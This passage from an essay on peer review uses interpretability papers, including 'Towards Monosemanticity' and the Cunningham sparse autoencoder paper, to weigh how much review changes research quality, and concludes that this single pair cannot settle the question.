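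Reviewed and unreviewed work aren't clearly separate either. Olah co-wrote "Feature Visualization" and was also an editor of Distill, which published it. ROME circulated as a preprint before NeurIPS accepted it. *Towards Monosemanticity* wasn't peer reviewed, but it had many outside readers.

The nearest thing to a fair test is to compare that paper with the one by Cunningham and colleagues. The two reported much the same finding within weeks of each other in 2023, but only the Cunningham paper went through review. Later criticisms of autoencoders apply to both, so review evidently didn't protect the Cunningham paper from them. But Cunningham had read a draft of the other paper, and both groups worked with similar ideas and tools, so this one pair can't show how much review changes in general.
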